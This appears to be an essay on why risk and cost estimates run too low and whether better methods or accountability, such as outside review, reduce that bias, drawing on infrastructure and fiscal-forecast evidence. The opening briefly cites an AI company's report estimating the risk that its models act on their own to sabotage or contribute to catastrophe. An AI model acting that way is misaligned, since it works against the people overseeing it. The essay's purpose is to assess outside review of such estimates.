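# How accountability and method affect bias in risk estimates, and what follows for outside review of AI risk assessments

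## What bias in a risk estimate is, and how method and accountability could each reduce it

Organisations often have to estimate the cost or risk of their own plans before the plans are approved. A transport agency forecasts what a new railway will cost, and a bank works out how much it could lose on its trades. These estimates tend to be too low, and the people who make them usually gain when they are. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. One is a better method of estimating, such as comparing a project with similar past projects. The other is accountability, meaning rules on who checks an estimate, who pays the checker, and what happens if the estimate is wrong.

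AI companies have recently begun to publish such estimates about their own products. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic sells those models, so it benefits from a low estimate. That does not make the estimate wrong, but it gives readers reason to ask how far to trust it. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the estimate, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is hard to tell from AI alone whether such reviews reduce bias, or whether a better method would reduce it more, because AI, unlike older fields, has no long record of outcomes to compare with the estimates.

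### Bias and spread

Bias here means the average error of a set of estimates in one direction. Spread means how widely the errors scatter around that average. Write *e* for the error of one estimate (the outcome minus the estimate) and *b* for the average of *e* over the whole set. Every error is then *b* plus a remainder, *e* − *b*. Square that sum and average it over the set, and the cross term vanishes, because the remainders average zero. What is left is

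mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the average squared remainder. When Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, interviewed the psychologist, Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important. Kahneman suspected that in many situations scatter does more damage than bias.

Suppose an agency budgets four bridges at £100 million each, and they cost £60 million, £80 million, £140 million and £160 million. The errors, in millions of pounds, are −40, −20, +40 and +60, so the bias is +10. The mean squared error is 1,800, and its square root, a fair measure of the typical error, is £42.4 million. If the agency adds £10 million to every budget, the bias falls to zero, but the typical error only falls to £41.2 million, so the change makes little difference to someone in charge of a single bridge.

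Real figures can look much like this. Flyvbjerg (2006) reported in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that bridges and tunnels cost on average 33.8% more than forecast, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 62.4. By the formula, the typical error was about 71% of the budget, and removing all the bias would have reduced it only to 62%. For railways, the average overrun was 44.7% and the standard deviation 38.4, so the same correction would have reduced the typical error much further, from 59% to 38%.

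Bias still matters where spread is large, because it remains after scattered errors cancel out over many projects. A treasury that paid for a hundred bridges like the four above would end up about £1 billion short. Similarly, if a regulator permits many activities at a stated accident risk of one in 10,000 a year, and the true risk is one in 1,000, it will see ten times the accidents it expected. It may need years to discover the error, since one quiet year would be unsurprising at either rate. The usual test for probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which also takes many forecasts to assess.

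Unbiased budgets can also lead to bad choices. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, pointed out that increasing every budget can remove the average overrun, but the funder may still pick the wrong projects, because some will turn out far more expensive than others and the increase doesn't identify which ones.

### Honest and deliberate underestimates

An average error can have more than one cause. Optimism bias is sincere underestimation of cost, time or risk. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate underestimation to win approval, money or lighter rules. The estimate alone doesn't show which of the two produced it.

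*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students took 55 days on average to complete their theses, 22 days longer than they had predicted. The students had little reason to deceive anyone about when they would finish, so their error reflects optimism. The evidence for misrepresentation comes mostly from interviews. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Flyvbjerg reports that a consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

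In 2003 Kahneman and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo explained overruns by optimism. Flyvbjerg replied in the *Harvard Business Review* that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. After further discussion, Kahneman and Flyvbjerg agreed that both causes operate. Optimism is nearly always present, while misrepresentation grows with the stakes and the political pressure and is probably the main cause in the largest projects.

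The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An honest estimator wants to be right and will welcome a method that helps. Flyvbjerg cites a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, the average rating was 20% lower. The question removed a good part of the error, although the students were still overconfident.

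By contrast, a city competing for a national railway grant loses the money to a rival if it alone corrects its forecast. The method does not change what the city stands to gain from a low forecast, so the city has no reason to adopt it and, if forced to use it, has every reason to argue that its own project is exceptional.

The line between sincere error and deliberate misrepresentation is not always clear. In a footnote to *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg acknowledged a "grey area" between them, though he counted people who decide to be optimistic as misrepresenting. Even people who are sincere may not act on a better estimate. Kahneman was once part of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished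 and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

A third source of bias is selection, which requires neither optimism nor deceit. Imagine three tunnels that will each cost £100 million. Honest engineers estimate £80 million, £100 million and £120 million, so their average error is zero. The funder builds the one that looks cheapest, and it runs £20 million over. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that a similar bias arises whenever uncertain estimates influence which projects go ahead, and that a stricter approval threshold makes it larger. A persistent overrun among selected projects can therefore come from honest mistakes, contrary to Flyvbjerg's argument that such mistakes would scatter around zero and so could not explain it. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens, and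 the interviews remain good evidence of it, but an average overrun alone is not proof that anyone lied or was too optimistic.

### Three accountability structures

Independent review means having an estimate examined by people the estimator does not choose, pay or control. In 2004 a committee of the Scottish Parliament appointed the engineering firm Ove Arup to check the case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, put the capital cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for contingency and optimism. Arup applied the government's allowances, which were based on overruns on past rail projects, and estimated that the project needed a budget of £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it. It called the promoter's case for a smaller allowance weak. Arup could report this to the committee, but a reviewer's finding does not by itself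 stop a project.

Gatekeeping is the power to withhold approval, money or market access until an estimate is accepted. The British Treasury used it in 2003, when it indicated to departments that funds for large projects would depend on a valid adjustment for optimism. Gatekeeping removes what a promoter gains from a low estimate if the gatekeeper is willing to refuse the project. Sweden's government must approve a transport project at three stages before construction starts, yet Eliasson found that projects in the national plan are very rarely cancelled, even when their costs rise. A promoter who knows this can get a project into the plan with a low early estimate and let the true cost emerge later.

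Liability is legal responsibility for harm or loss caused by a wrong estimate. Investors in a Brisbane road tunnel sued AECOM, the firm that had forecast its traffic, alleging that it lacked reasonable grounds for the forecast. The offer document included AECOM's "base" scenario but left out a more conservative one meant for banks. The Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$121 million in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016), ten years after the offer document. According to Maurice Blackburn, the investors' law firm, the tunnel has carried on average less than 25% of the forecast traffic. The parties settled without any admission of liability, according to *River City Motorway* by Omni Bridgeway, the claim's funder, so no court found the forecast unreasonable. This kind of liability has to work by making forecasters fear a penalty that may come years later, and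 it requires victims who can show a loss and afford to sue.

Arup, the careful checker in Edinburgh, later settled a suit over revenue forecasts for an Australian toll road, the trade magazine ENR reported. The settlement proves nothing about the forecasts, but the case shows that a firm can check estimates on one project and be sued over forecasts on another. Its reputation alone is therefore little help in deciding which figures to believe.

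### Four rival hypotheses

Method alone may be enough to correct bias. Flyvbjerg made this case for reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the outcomes of similar past projects. He argued that it bypasses both optimism and misrepresentation because nobody's hopes for the current project enter the calculation. It should also deal with selection, if the past projects were selected in a similar way. Its weakness is that people still have to choose the past projects and agree to use the result. The Edinburgh promoter had access to the government's figures but chose a smaller allowance.

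Accountability alone may be enough, since people who lose by being wrong will find a good method themselves. Flyvbjerg's finding that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years, despite all the money spent on data and models, supports this view less than it seems to, because none of the several hundred forecasts in the underlying studies was a reference class forecast. Over those 70 years, forecasters refined their ordinary techniques but hardly tried methods designed to remove bias.

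A third possibility, which Flyvbjerg also argues for in the same article, is that method and accountability "must go hand in hand". Where pressure is high, forecasters will not use a method that gives honest estimates unless something rewards accuracy, and reviewers need a method to say what the right figure would have been. This argument seems to conflict with the claim that the method bypasses deliberate bias. Both claims can be true only if the method works when people use it and accountability makes them use it.

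Method and accountability may both matter less than how soon the truth becomes known. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that sound intuitive judgment requires a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, while the planner of a railway may have retired before it opens. Flyvbjerg and colleagues arranged kinds of estimate on a grid by incentives and the chance to learn, and put weather forecasts in the corner relatively free of error.

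Two other entries on that grid suggest that bias has more than one cause. Accountability can leave optimism in place when feedback is missing. Entrepreneurs who own most of their company are about as accountable as people can be, because they bear their own losses, yet a third of them regard success as certain while more than 80% of such ventures fail. Deception can also persist despite feedback if accountability is missing. Makers of computer games release titles often and quickly learn whether they met a date, yet they keep announcing dates they miss, apparently to hold off competitors' sales. These examples were chosen to fit the grid, however, and nobody has tested it by placing a random sample of forecasts on it.

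Accountability is also hard to separate from the speed of feedback, because nobody can punish an error before it is discovered. A large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, while an electoral term lasts about four years, so the politician who announced the budget has often left office by the time the final cost is known.

### Evidence that could separate them

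The clearest way to separate the effects of method and accountability is to vary one while holding the other constant. For example, a researcher could compare two regions that use the same forecasting method, one where the promoter applies it and one where an outsider does. If bias is equally small in both, the method explains the result. If bias remains only where the promoter makes the estimates, the difference is due to accountability. The researcher could also compare estimators who use different methods but answer to the same auditor under the same penalties. If a method reduces bias only under strict rules, and strict rules reduce bias only with that method, both are necessary. To test the effect of speed, the researcher would compare short and long forecasts by the same people under the same rules.

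Such matched pairs rarely occur naturally, and staggered reforms are the next best thing. When some regions adopt a rule a few years before others, researchers can compare early and late adopters over the same period, so that a jump in the price of steel, for example, affects both groups. This works less well if the regions that adopted the rule early were already the keenest to improve. Random assignment avoids this problem because a lottery decides who gets the independent checker, so the two groups should differ only by chance.

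Most of the available evidence is weaker than this. Eliasson counts comparatively few studies that have shown any remedy for cost overruns to work. The most common design compares average error before and after a reform, but error can fall for reasons other than the reform. Governments tend to act after an unusually bad run of overruns, which is likely to give way to a more ordinary one anyway. They also often introduce several reforms at once. Britain introduced its new forecasting method and its new condition for funding within about a year of each other, so we cannot tell from a later drop in overruns which of them mattered.

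The way bias is measured can also change. Eliasson found that in Sweden, cost estimates for projects rose by an average of 28% between early and late planning, but final costs exceeded the estimate at the go-ahead by only about 7%. A government that started measuring overruns from the go-ahead instead of from early planning could report a large improvement in accuracy without changing any forecasts. Selection can also hide a real improvement, because a tougher approval threshold raises the average overrun among approved projects even if the estimators have become no worse.

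Bias in a cost estimate can also fall because spending rises to meet the estimate. Flyvbjerg warned that larger budgets may weaken cost control, since builders spend reserves simply because they are there. If a road that would have cost £120 million costs £132 million because its budget was raised to that amount, there is no overrun, but the public has paid £12 million more.

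## Cost estimates for roads and railways in Britain, the United States and Norway

Roads and railways provide one of the longest records of cost estimates that turned out too low. Governments announce a budget before they build, and the accounts later show the actual cost. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) brings together studies from several decades. In the 1980s, Morris and Hough surveyed more than 3,500 projects and found that overruns of 40% to 200% were common. In 1992, Pickrell found that seven of eight American rail transit projects had cost between 17% and more than 150% above forecast. Little had changed by 2009, when Flyvbjerg and colleagues described overruns of 50% as common and overruns above 100% as not unusual.

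Some countries did better. Eight out of ten road projects on Vancouver Island overran, but only by 5.9% on average. In Slovenia the average overrun on highways fell from 30% in the late 1990s to 19% afterwards. The average was 7.9% across 620 Norwegian road projects from the early 1990s, most of them small, but individual projects ranged from 58.5% under their estimates to 183% over. Flyvbjerg's finding that forecasts had not improved in 70 years comes from projects pooled from around the world, and one country's record can be quite different.

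### How reference class forecasting works

Engineers ordinarily estimate a project's cost by listing the parts in its plan, such as tunnels, tracks and stations, and adding up what each should cost. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster instead chooses a group of comparable past projects, called the reference class, and works out how far their final costs departed from their estimates. The forecaster then uses the distribution of those differences to decide how much to add to the new estimate. This addition is called the uplift.

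The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) lists uplifts that the consultancy Oxford Global Projects calculated for the Department for Transport. For 355 railways, the average overrun was 30%. Half of them overran by no more than 19%, and 80% by no more than 60%. The average is higher than the midpoint because a few projects had very large overruns. On these figures, a railway estimated to cost £100 million needs a budget of £119 million for an even chance of staying within it (the P50 budget) and £160 million for an 80% chance (the P80 budget). The starting estimate must leave out any allowance for risk, or the budget would cover the same risks twice.

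Those figures apply when a project is ready for final approval. At the earliest stage of planning, the average uplift for a railway is 56% and the P80 uplift is 121%, but the P50 uplift is still 19%, which Oxford Global Projects had not expected. One explanation it offers is that planners become attached to an early figure and barely revise it, so the typical estimate is as far out at the end of planning as at the start. The early uplifts deserve some caution, because the P80 uplift for railways, roads, bridges and buildings alike is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the earliest stage than at final approval. That looks like a single adjustment applied to every type of project rather than separate measurements.

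The result also depends heavily on the reference class. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of 61 articles, cites a P50 uplift for rail of 40%, which Flyvbjerg gave in 2008. By 2020 the uplift had fallen to 19%, after the rail class in the British guidance had grown from 46 projects to 355. A railway estimated at £100 million would have had a P50 budget of £140 million with the 2008 uplift and £119 million with the 2020 one.

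A narrow reference class resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases. Oxford Global Projects had data on 202 British roads and recommended using those, but it considered 18 British railways too few and recommended the international class instead. A new kind of project may have no reference class at all. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so researchers have suggested comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

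Oxford Global Projects also reviewed the research on the method and concluded that it was still best practice. The firm has an interest in that conclusion, because its database, which incorporates Flyvbjerg's, supplies the figures that the method needs.

### British and American projects after 2003

In 2003 the British Treasury made the method mandatory for its own projects above £40 million and for transport projects above £5 million. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large transport projects that were approved after that date and opened before 2019. After inflation, they cost 5% more than their budgets on average, and 62% stayed within a P50 budget, which a project should have a 50% chance of meeting. In an earlier study for the Treasury, the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald had found an average overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects.

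The projects varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40%. With only 39 projects, the underlying average could plausibly be between about −8% and +18%. Even 18% is well below 38%, so chance is not a convincing explanation for the gap.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Park had to borrow it from Mott MacDonald because departments no longer held the records of older projects. Mott MacDonald had studied public projects in general, but 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. In the British government's data, British roads overran by an average of 20%, measured from an estimate with no allowance for risk. If a department adds the P50 uplift for British roads, 18%, to such an estimate, the average overrun falls to about 2%. Park's 5% is therefore close to what would happen if budgets rose and costs stayed the same.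 That would still be a success for a method designed to produce realistic budgets, but it would not mean that roads cost less to build.

Park's sample also leaves out cancelled and unfinished projects. A railway approved in 2008 and still under construction in 2019 is not included, although projects that take so long have often gone wrong. Park acknowledges that many of the worst projects are missing for this reason. Park also measures cost growth only from the point when a project is fully designed, after much of the usual growth has happened.

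As a comparison, Park used 68 American projects from the same years that did not use reference class forecasting. Their estimators relied on Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a cost for each part of the project from a range and adds up the results. The ranges usually come from the estimators' own judgment. American rules called for P70 budgets, which should be enough 70% of the time. Only 53% of the projects stayed within these budgets, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance.

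The average American overrun was 7.7%. Park raised the British budgets to the P70 level, which made them roughly 10% larger, and the British average became an underrun of 4.7%. The difference between the countries was statistically significant for all projects together (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09), which made up 88% of the sample.

American budgets also had a smaller spread, with a standard deviation of 27%. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 40% of the budget in Britain and 28% in the United States. Cantarelli and colleagues cite Park as evidence that reference class forecasting gives more accurate estimates than Monte Carlo simulation. That holds for the average of many projects, but the budget for a single project was likely to be further from the final cost in Britain than in the United States.

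Accountability also differed between the two countries. British funding depended on the new adjustment, so Park's figures cannot be used to separate the effect of the method from that of the funding condition. In the United States, a project's sponsor drew up the financial plan, the sponsor's chief executive certified it, and the federal government had to approve it before releasing money for construction. Certification and federal approval were evidently not enough to make the P70 budgets reliable.

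The private finance projects in Mott MacDonald's study suggest that accountability can reduce bias without the method. Eleven projects funded by private investors overran by 1% on average, against 47% for 39 conventional ones. Mott MacDonald credited the transfer of risk to private firms and the careful preparation that private finance required. Eleven projects is a small sample, though, and an overrun that a contractor has agreed to absorb may never appear in the public accounts. In Park's sample, eight private finance projects from after 2003 overran by 9%, slightly more than the conventional projects in that sample.

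### Whether the method works against deliberate underestimates

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how much reference class forecasting can help when promoters want a low figure. Although Flyvbjerg has argued that the method bypasses deliberate bias, he wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should reduce both deliberate and unintentional bias, but only if an independent agency carried out the check.

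Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed partly because they used "optimism bias" differently. Kahneman applied it to any overly optimistic estimate, sincere or not, while Flyvbjerg applied it only to sincere ones. Their positions are also closer because Kahneman assumed that someone else would check how promoters used the method, and Flyvbjerg's doubt was that promoters under pressure would use it honestly. Park concluded that the British results supported Kahneman, but Park had no measure of which low estimates were deliberate, and British promoters needed the Treasury's money. The results are compatible with Kahneman's view, but they don't show what would happen if nobody enforced the method.

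A promoter can defeat an uplift by submitting a lower estimate to offset it. Suppose an honest estimate for a railway is £100 million and such railways usually cost £130 million. A 30% uplift then gives the right budget. But a promoter who wants a budget of £100 million can submit an estimate of £77 million, which the uplift will raise to £100 million. The railway will still cost £130 million, 30% over budget. If many promoters did this, final costs would average 69% above the initial estimates. Once those projects entered the reference class, the uplift would rise to 69%, and an honest promoter's £100 million railway would get a budget of £169 million, making it look more expensive than rivals with understated estimates.

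Cantarelli and colleagues found warnings of this kind of manipulation in several studies, and also found that most tests of the method had favourable results. For example, the method improved the forecasts in a study of 420 Turkish public buildings. But Park pointed out that such tests usually apply the method to finished projects. The promoters of those projects did not know about the uplift when they made their estimates, so they could not adjust to it. The tests can therefore show that the arithmetic works, but not whether people would change their estimates to offset the uplift.

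Themsen (2019) avoided that limitation by following a Danish public project costing billions of kroner while its planners were still making their estimates. The method did not improve the estimates. According to Themsen, the people who applied it had a stake in the result. This was a single project, but Flyvbjerg's doubts should apply to cases of this kind. Better estimates do not guarantee better decisions. A study of 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall gain.

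Cantarelli and colleagues recommend having one team make the initial estimate and another apply the uplift, along with independent reviews. The recommendation follows from the problem of manipulation, but they cite no study that compares projects with and without separate teams.

### Norway's outside estimates

Norway came closer to that arrangement. In the late 1990s a government working group found that eight of the 11 large public projects it examined had overrun. From 2000 the Ministry of Finance required an outside check on projects with an estimated cost above 500 million kroner (about €60 million). The threshold rose to 750 million in 2011. The scheme covers railways, defence and public buildings as well as roads, but not the oil sector or state-owned companies.

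The agency responsible for the project first makes its own estimate. The finance ministry then appoints consultants from firms that have competed for the work, excluding any that have already been involved in the project. The consultants examine the agency's documents, make their own estimate of the cost and its uncertainty, and recommend a budget. Parliament votes after this review, and can choose a different budget or reject the project. Since 2005, consultants have also reviewed the choice of project before the cabinet decides whether to plan it in detail.

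The consultants and the agency both calculate a P50 and a P85 figure. Parliament normally sets the budget a little below P85, leaving out the cost of features that the builders could drop if money ran short. The agency needs its ministry's consent to spend more than a lower limit, roughly P50. If P50 is 1 billion kroner and P85 is 1.2 billion, parliament sets aside nearly 1.2 billion, but the agency can spend only about 1 billion without that consent. The lower limit addresses Flyvbjerg's worry that builders will spend a reserve simply because it is there.

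Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 from after it. The average error went from an overrun of 13% to an underrun of 11%, and the share of projects that overran fell from 72% to 27%. The standard deviation of the errors fell only from about 22% to 17%. They concluded that the scheme had reduced overruns but not made the estimates more accurate, because the road authority now overestimated its costs.

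That conclusion does not fit the figures they used. They measured errors against the P85 budget, which should exceed the final cost of 85% of projects. About three of the 22 projects should therefore have overrun, but six did. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17%, correct P85 budgets would also have left about 18% unspent on average, but these left 11%. Both results suggest that the budgets were slightly too low, although with so few projects, chance could explain them.

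Odeck and colleagues also found that the consultants' estimates were closer to the final cost, which was 3% lower on average. These estimates would have been nearly unbiased as P50 estimates but much too low as P85 budgets, because projects would have exceeded such budgets more than four times in ten.

The same issue affects the comparison over time. The paper treats the estimates from both periods as P85 figures, but it does not explain how the road authority produced P85 figures in the 1990s. If the older estimates were really closer to P50, then moving to P85 would by itself have lowered the measured error by around 20 percentage points, out of a total change of 24. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from setting aside more money.

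Later studies of the scheme cover other kinds of project. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports that 80% of projects stayed within parliament's budget, about what one would expect from a budget set slightly below P85. In *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), Welde and Klakegg found that about 25% of 96 government projects overran, which they considered reasonably good. This is still more than the 15% that P85 implies, and with 96 projects the difference is harder to attribute to chance.

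| Projects | How often the budget should hold | How often it held | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 British transport projects (Park) | 50% | 62% | Promoter's estimate plus an uplift from past projects |
| 68 American transport projects (Park) | 70% | 53% | Sponsor's estimate using Monte Carlo simulation |
| 22 Norwegian road projects (Odeck and colleagues) | About 85% | 73% | Road authority's estimate, checked by outside consultants |
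| 96 Norwegian government projects (Welde and Klakegg) | Slightly under 85% | About 75% | Agency's estimate, checked by outside consultants |

American and Norwegian estimators both worked with probabilities, but Norwegian projects stayed within budget at closer to the intended rate. This is consistent with outside consultants making estimators more honest about risk, though the two countries differ in many other ways. Norwegian defence projects suggest one way this could work. FFI's *External quality assurance of defence investment projects* reports that outside reviewers consistently consider a project more uncertain than its own staff do. A wider range of possible costs means a higher P85 budget, even if both sides agree on the P50.

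### What the review contributed

Odeck and colleagues used smaller road projects, which needed no outside review, to check whether estimates had improved for all projects. For projects below 50 million kroner, the average overrun was 10.9% before 2000 and 11.4% afterwards. For those between 50 and 100 million, it went from 6.6% to 7.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. A general change, such as slower growth in construction prices, is therefore unlikely to explain the smaller overruns on large projects, because it would have affected small projects too.

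Among all projects above 100 million kroner, the average went from an overrun of 9.4% to an underrun of 3.8%. Many of these projects were below the threshold for review, but Odeck and colleagues report that their estimates seem to have improved too. They suggest that the road authority applied what it had learned from the reviewed projects to the others, since it estimates all its larger projects in the same way. The reorganisation of the road authority, which Odeck had suggested as a cause in an earlier study, or another change may instead have improved the estimates. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the figures for the wider group do not quite match those for the largest projects. The biggest underrun is 39% in the wider group but 47% among the largest projects, which that group should include.

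Agencies seemed to respond to the reviews. Magnussen and Olsson (2006) found that the gap between the agencies' estimates and the consultants' narrowed steadily after the scheme began. Agencies may have become more careful because they expected a review, or they may have learned from the consultants' methods. A further study of the scheme, *External quality assurance of cost estimates in major public projects* (Berg and Nyhus, 2024), examined learning.

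The evaluations cannot separate the effect of outside review from the effect of method, because Norway changed both. The working group had called for standard ways of estimating costs, and the scheme required estimates with probabilities instead of single figures. Welde and Klakegg credit the combination of better estimation and outside review.

Sweden provides some evidence of how the method works without independent review. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, which compares Sweden and Norway, describes how the Swedish transport agencies applied a similar probabilistic method to more than 300 projects for the national plan of 2010–2021. The agencies check their own estimates, sometimes with consultants they hire, and no ministry has the gatekeeping role that the finance ministry has in Norway. In 2011, Lundberg and colleagues found that the Swedish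 estimated ranges were considerably narrower than past outcomes justified. Norway's defence reviewers, by contrast, push for wider ranges.

The final results are harder to compare because Sweden has struggled to keep reliable records of project costs and neither country routinely evaluates finished projects. Norwegian costs rise substantially before parliament votes, much as Eliasson found in Sweden, and official overrun figures exclude this increase. According to the comparison, Norway avoids overruns partly by setting larger budgets, and neither country has stopped politicians from building poor projects.

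In both Norway and Sweden, city and regional politicians make deals with the national government before a project enters formal planning. Norwegian projects must still go through outside review before they get money, whereas Swedish politicians have more room to go around the normal process. A clearer test of the effect of independence would keep the kind of forecast the same and change only who makes it. This is roughly what happens when a government hands its budget forecasts to an independent fiscal council.

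### Overruns from selection alone

An average overrun counts as a sign of biased estimates in all these comparisons, but choosing projects by their estimates can produce one even when the estimates are unbiased. To illustrate this, Eliasson and Fosgerau imagined an analyst picking the 100 proposals with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs from 461 proposals for the same Swedish national plan.

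A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 461 proposed roads offer the same benefits, and their true costs average £100 million with a standard deviation of £20 million. Engineers estimate each cost with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of £10 million, and the funder approves the 100 roads with the lowest estimates. If costs and errors follow bell curves, the approved roads have an average estimate of about £70 million and an average true cost of about £76 million. The overrun is 9%, because the approved roads include many whose costs the engineers happened to underestimate. It rises to 12% if the funder approves only 50 roads, and to 31% if the funder approves 100 but the errors are twice as large.

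The funder still does better than by choosing at random, since the approved roads cost £76 million on average, compared with £100 million for the whole list. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that choosing by forecast does better than choosing at random whenever better projects tend to get better forecasts. They used this result to answer Flyvbjerg's claim that large errors make such forecasts strongly misleading as a guide to what to build.

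Adding 9% to every estimate in the example would not change the funder's choice, because the same 100 roads would still have the lowest estimates. An uplift could change that choice only if it varied between types of project. British uplifts do vary in this way, so a railway and a road that are both first estimated at £100 million have different estimates after the department adds its uplifts.

Eliasson and Fosgerau proposed a way to look for selection in the records of finished projects. A poor project is unlikely to win approval unless its forecast is too favourable, while a very good one can win with an accurate forecast. If projects were selected this way, and forecast errors do not depend on how good a project is, the least valuable finished projects should have the most exaggerated forecasts.

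Selection can explain overruns only where estimates affect which projects go ahead, and in Norway they may hardly do so. Eliasson and others compared road decisions in Norway and Sweden in 2015 and found that neither costs nor benefits seemed to influence which projects Norway chose. Selection is therefore a weak explanation for the 13% average overrun on large Norwegian roads before 2000, unless proposals that looked expensive were dropped before reaching the official list. In Sweden the ratio of benefits to costs had more influence, especially on civil servants, so selection could explain more of the overrun there.

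## Government budget forecasts before and after independent fiscal councils

A government planning its budget must forecast economic growth, because growth largely determines tax revenue. In most countries the finance ministry makes this forecast. An independent fiscal council is a public body outside the ministry's control that either makes the forecast itself or publishes an opinion on the ministry's. By 2021, 29 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had one (OECD 2024). A council can change who makes or checks the forecast while forecasting methods stay much the same. Councils therefore offer a closer test of accountability alone than Norway's scheme for large projects, which introduced outside consultants and a new estimation method together.

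### Why a finance ministry gains from a rosy forecast

A minister who forecasts healthy budgets can cut taxes or raise spending without saying who will pay. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, estimated that when growth is one percentage point lower than forecast, the budget balance is worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP. Suppose a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion and an unbiased forecast would show a deficit of €34 billion. The ministry can publish a deficit of about €29 billion by raising its growth forecast one percentage point, without changing any tax or programme. The actual deficit is known only a year or more later, when the ministry can blame the economy. As Frankel pointed out, nobody can prove what an unbiased growth forecast would have been.

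In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over the following ten years, which helped persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of $5 trillion.

Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, with what happened. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and the bias was larger in forecasts of years further ahead.

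| Forecast horizon | Budget balance too favourable by (% of GDP) | Growth too high by (points) | Extra budget error for each 1% of output above trend, all countries (% of GDP) | The same, euro countries under the deficit cap (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The American and British forecasts for three years ahead were too favourable by around 3% of GDP. That was about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so their governments repeatedly and wrongly forecast that the deficit would disappear. In contrast, the forecasts of South Africa, Canada and New Zealand were too pessimistic on average.

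Forecasts were more optimistic when the economy was above its long-run trend (fourth column) and when it was far below trend. Governments seem to have expected booms to last and slumps to end quickly.

Some of this may be honest error. Frankel measured booms against a trend fitted to the whole period, including the crash of 2008–09. The years just before the crash therefore look like a boom partly because of the crash itself, which a forecaster in 2006 could not know about. But the crash can't account for everything, because Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that European budget forecasts were generally too optimistic before it as well, though by less.

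### A deficit cap without an independent forecast

Under the Stability and Growth Pact, countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. For many years, their own finance ministries supplied the forecasts of whether they would. A government above the cap could forecast that its deficit would soon fall instead of cutting it.

Frankel found that budget forecasts made two years ahead were more optimistic in countries under the pact than in other countries, by about 0.9% of GDP. For forecasts one and three years ahead, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The extra optimism appeared mainly in booms. The table shows that euro countries' errors rose about twice as fast with the boom as those of all 33 countries together. However, the regression for euro countries did not estimate a separate boom effect for the other countries, which weakens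 this evidence.

Frankel and Schreger found that governments in 17 European countries forecast that 0.47 of each extra point of deficit would disappear within a year, but only 0.17 did. Euro governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficits were already above the pact's 3% cap, which is when they had most to gain from a rosy forecast. Some of the gap may not be deceit, because an official forecast can be a sincere plan that parliament or the spending ministries later fail to carry out. The cap is also not the only cause of optimism. *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports that governments in the United States, Britain and Sweden, none of which uses the euro, overestimate short-term growth by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

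Countries had to meet limits on deficits to join the euro. In the five years before entry, their growth forecasts were too optimistic but their budget forecasts were not. Frankel interprets this to mean that they actually reduced their deficits, or at least the deficits they reported, because existing members could still refuse them. After entry, the main threat was a fine, which would have increased the deficit of a country that had already failed to reduce it. Euro countries large and small repeatedly broke the limit. The power to refuse entry seems to have had some effect, but it ended once a country joined.

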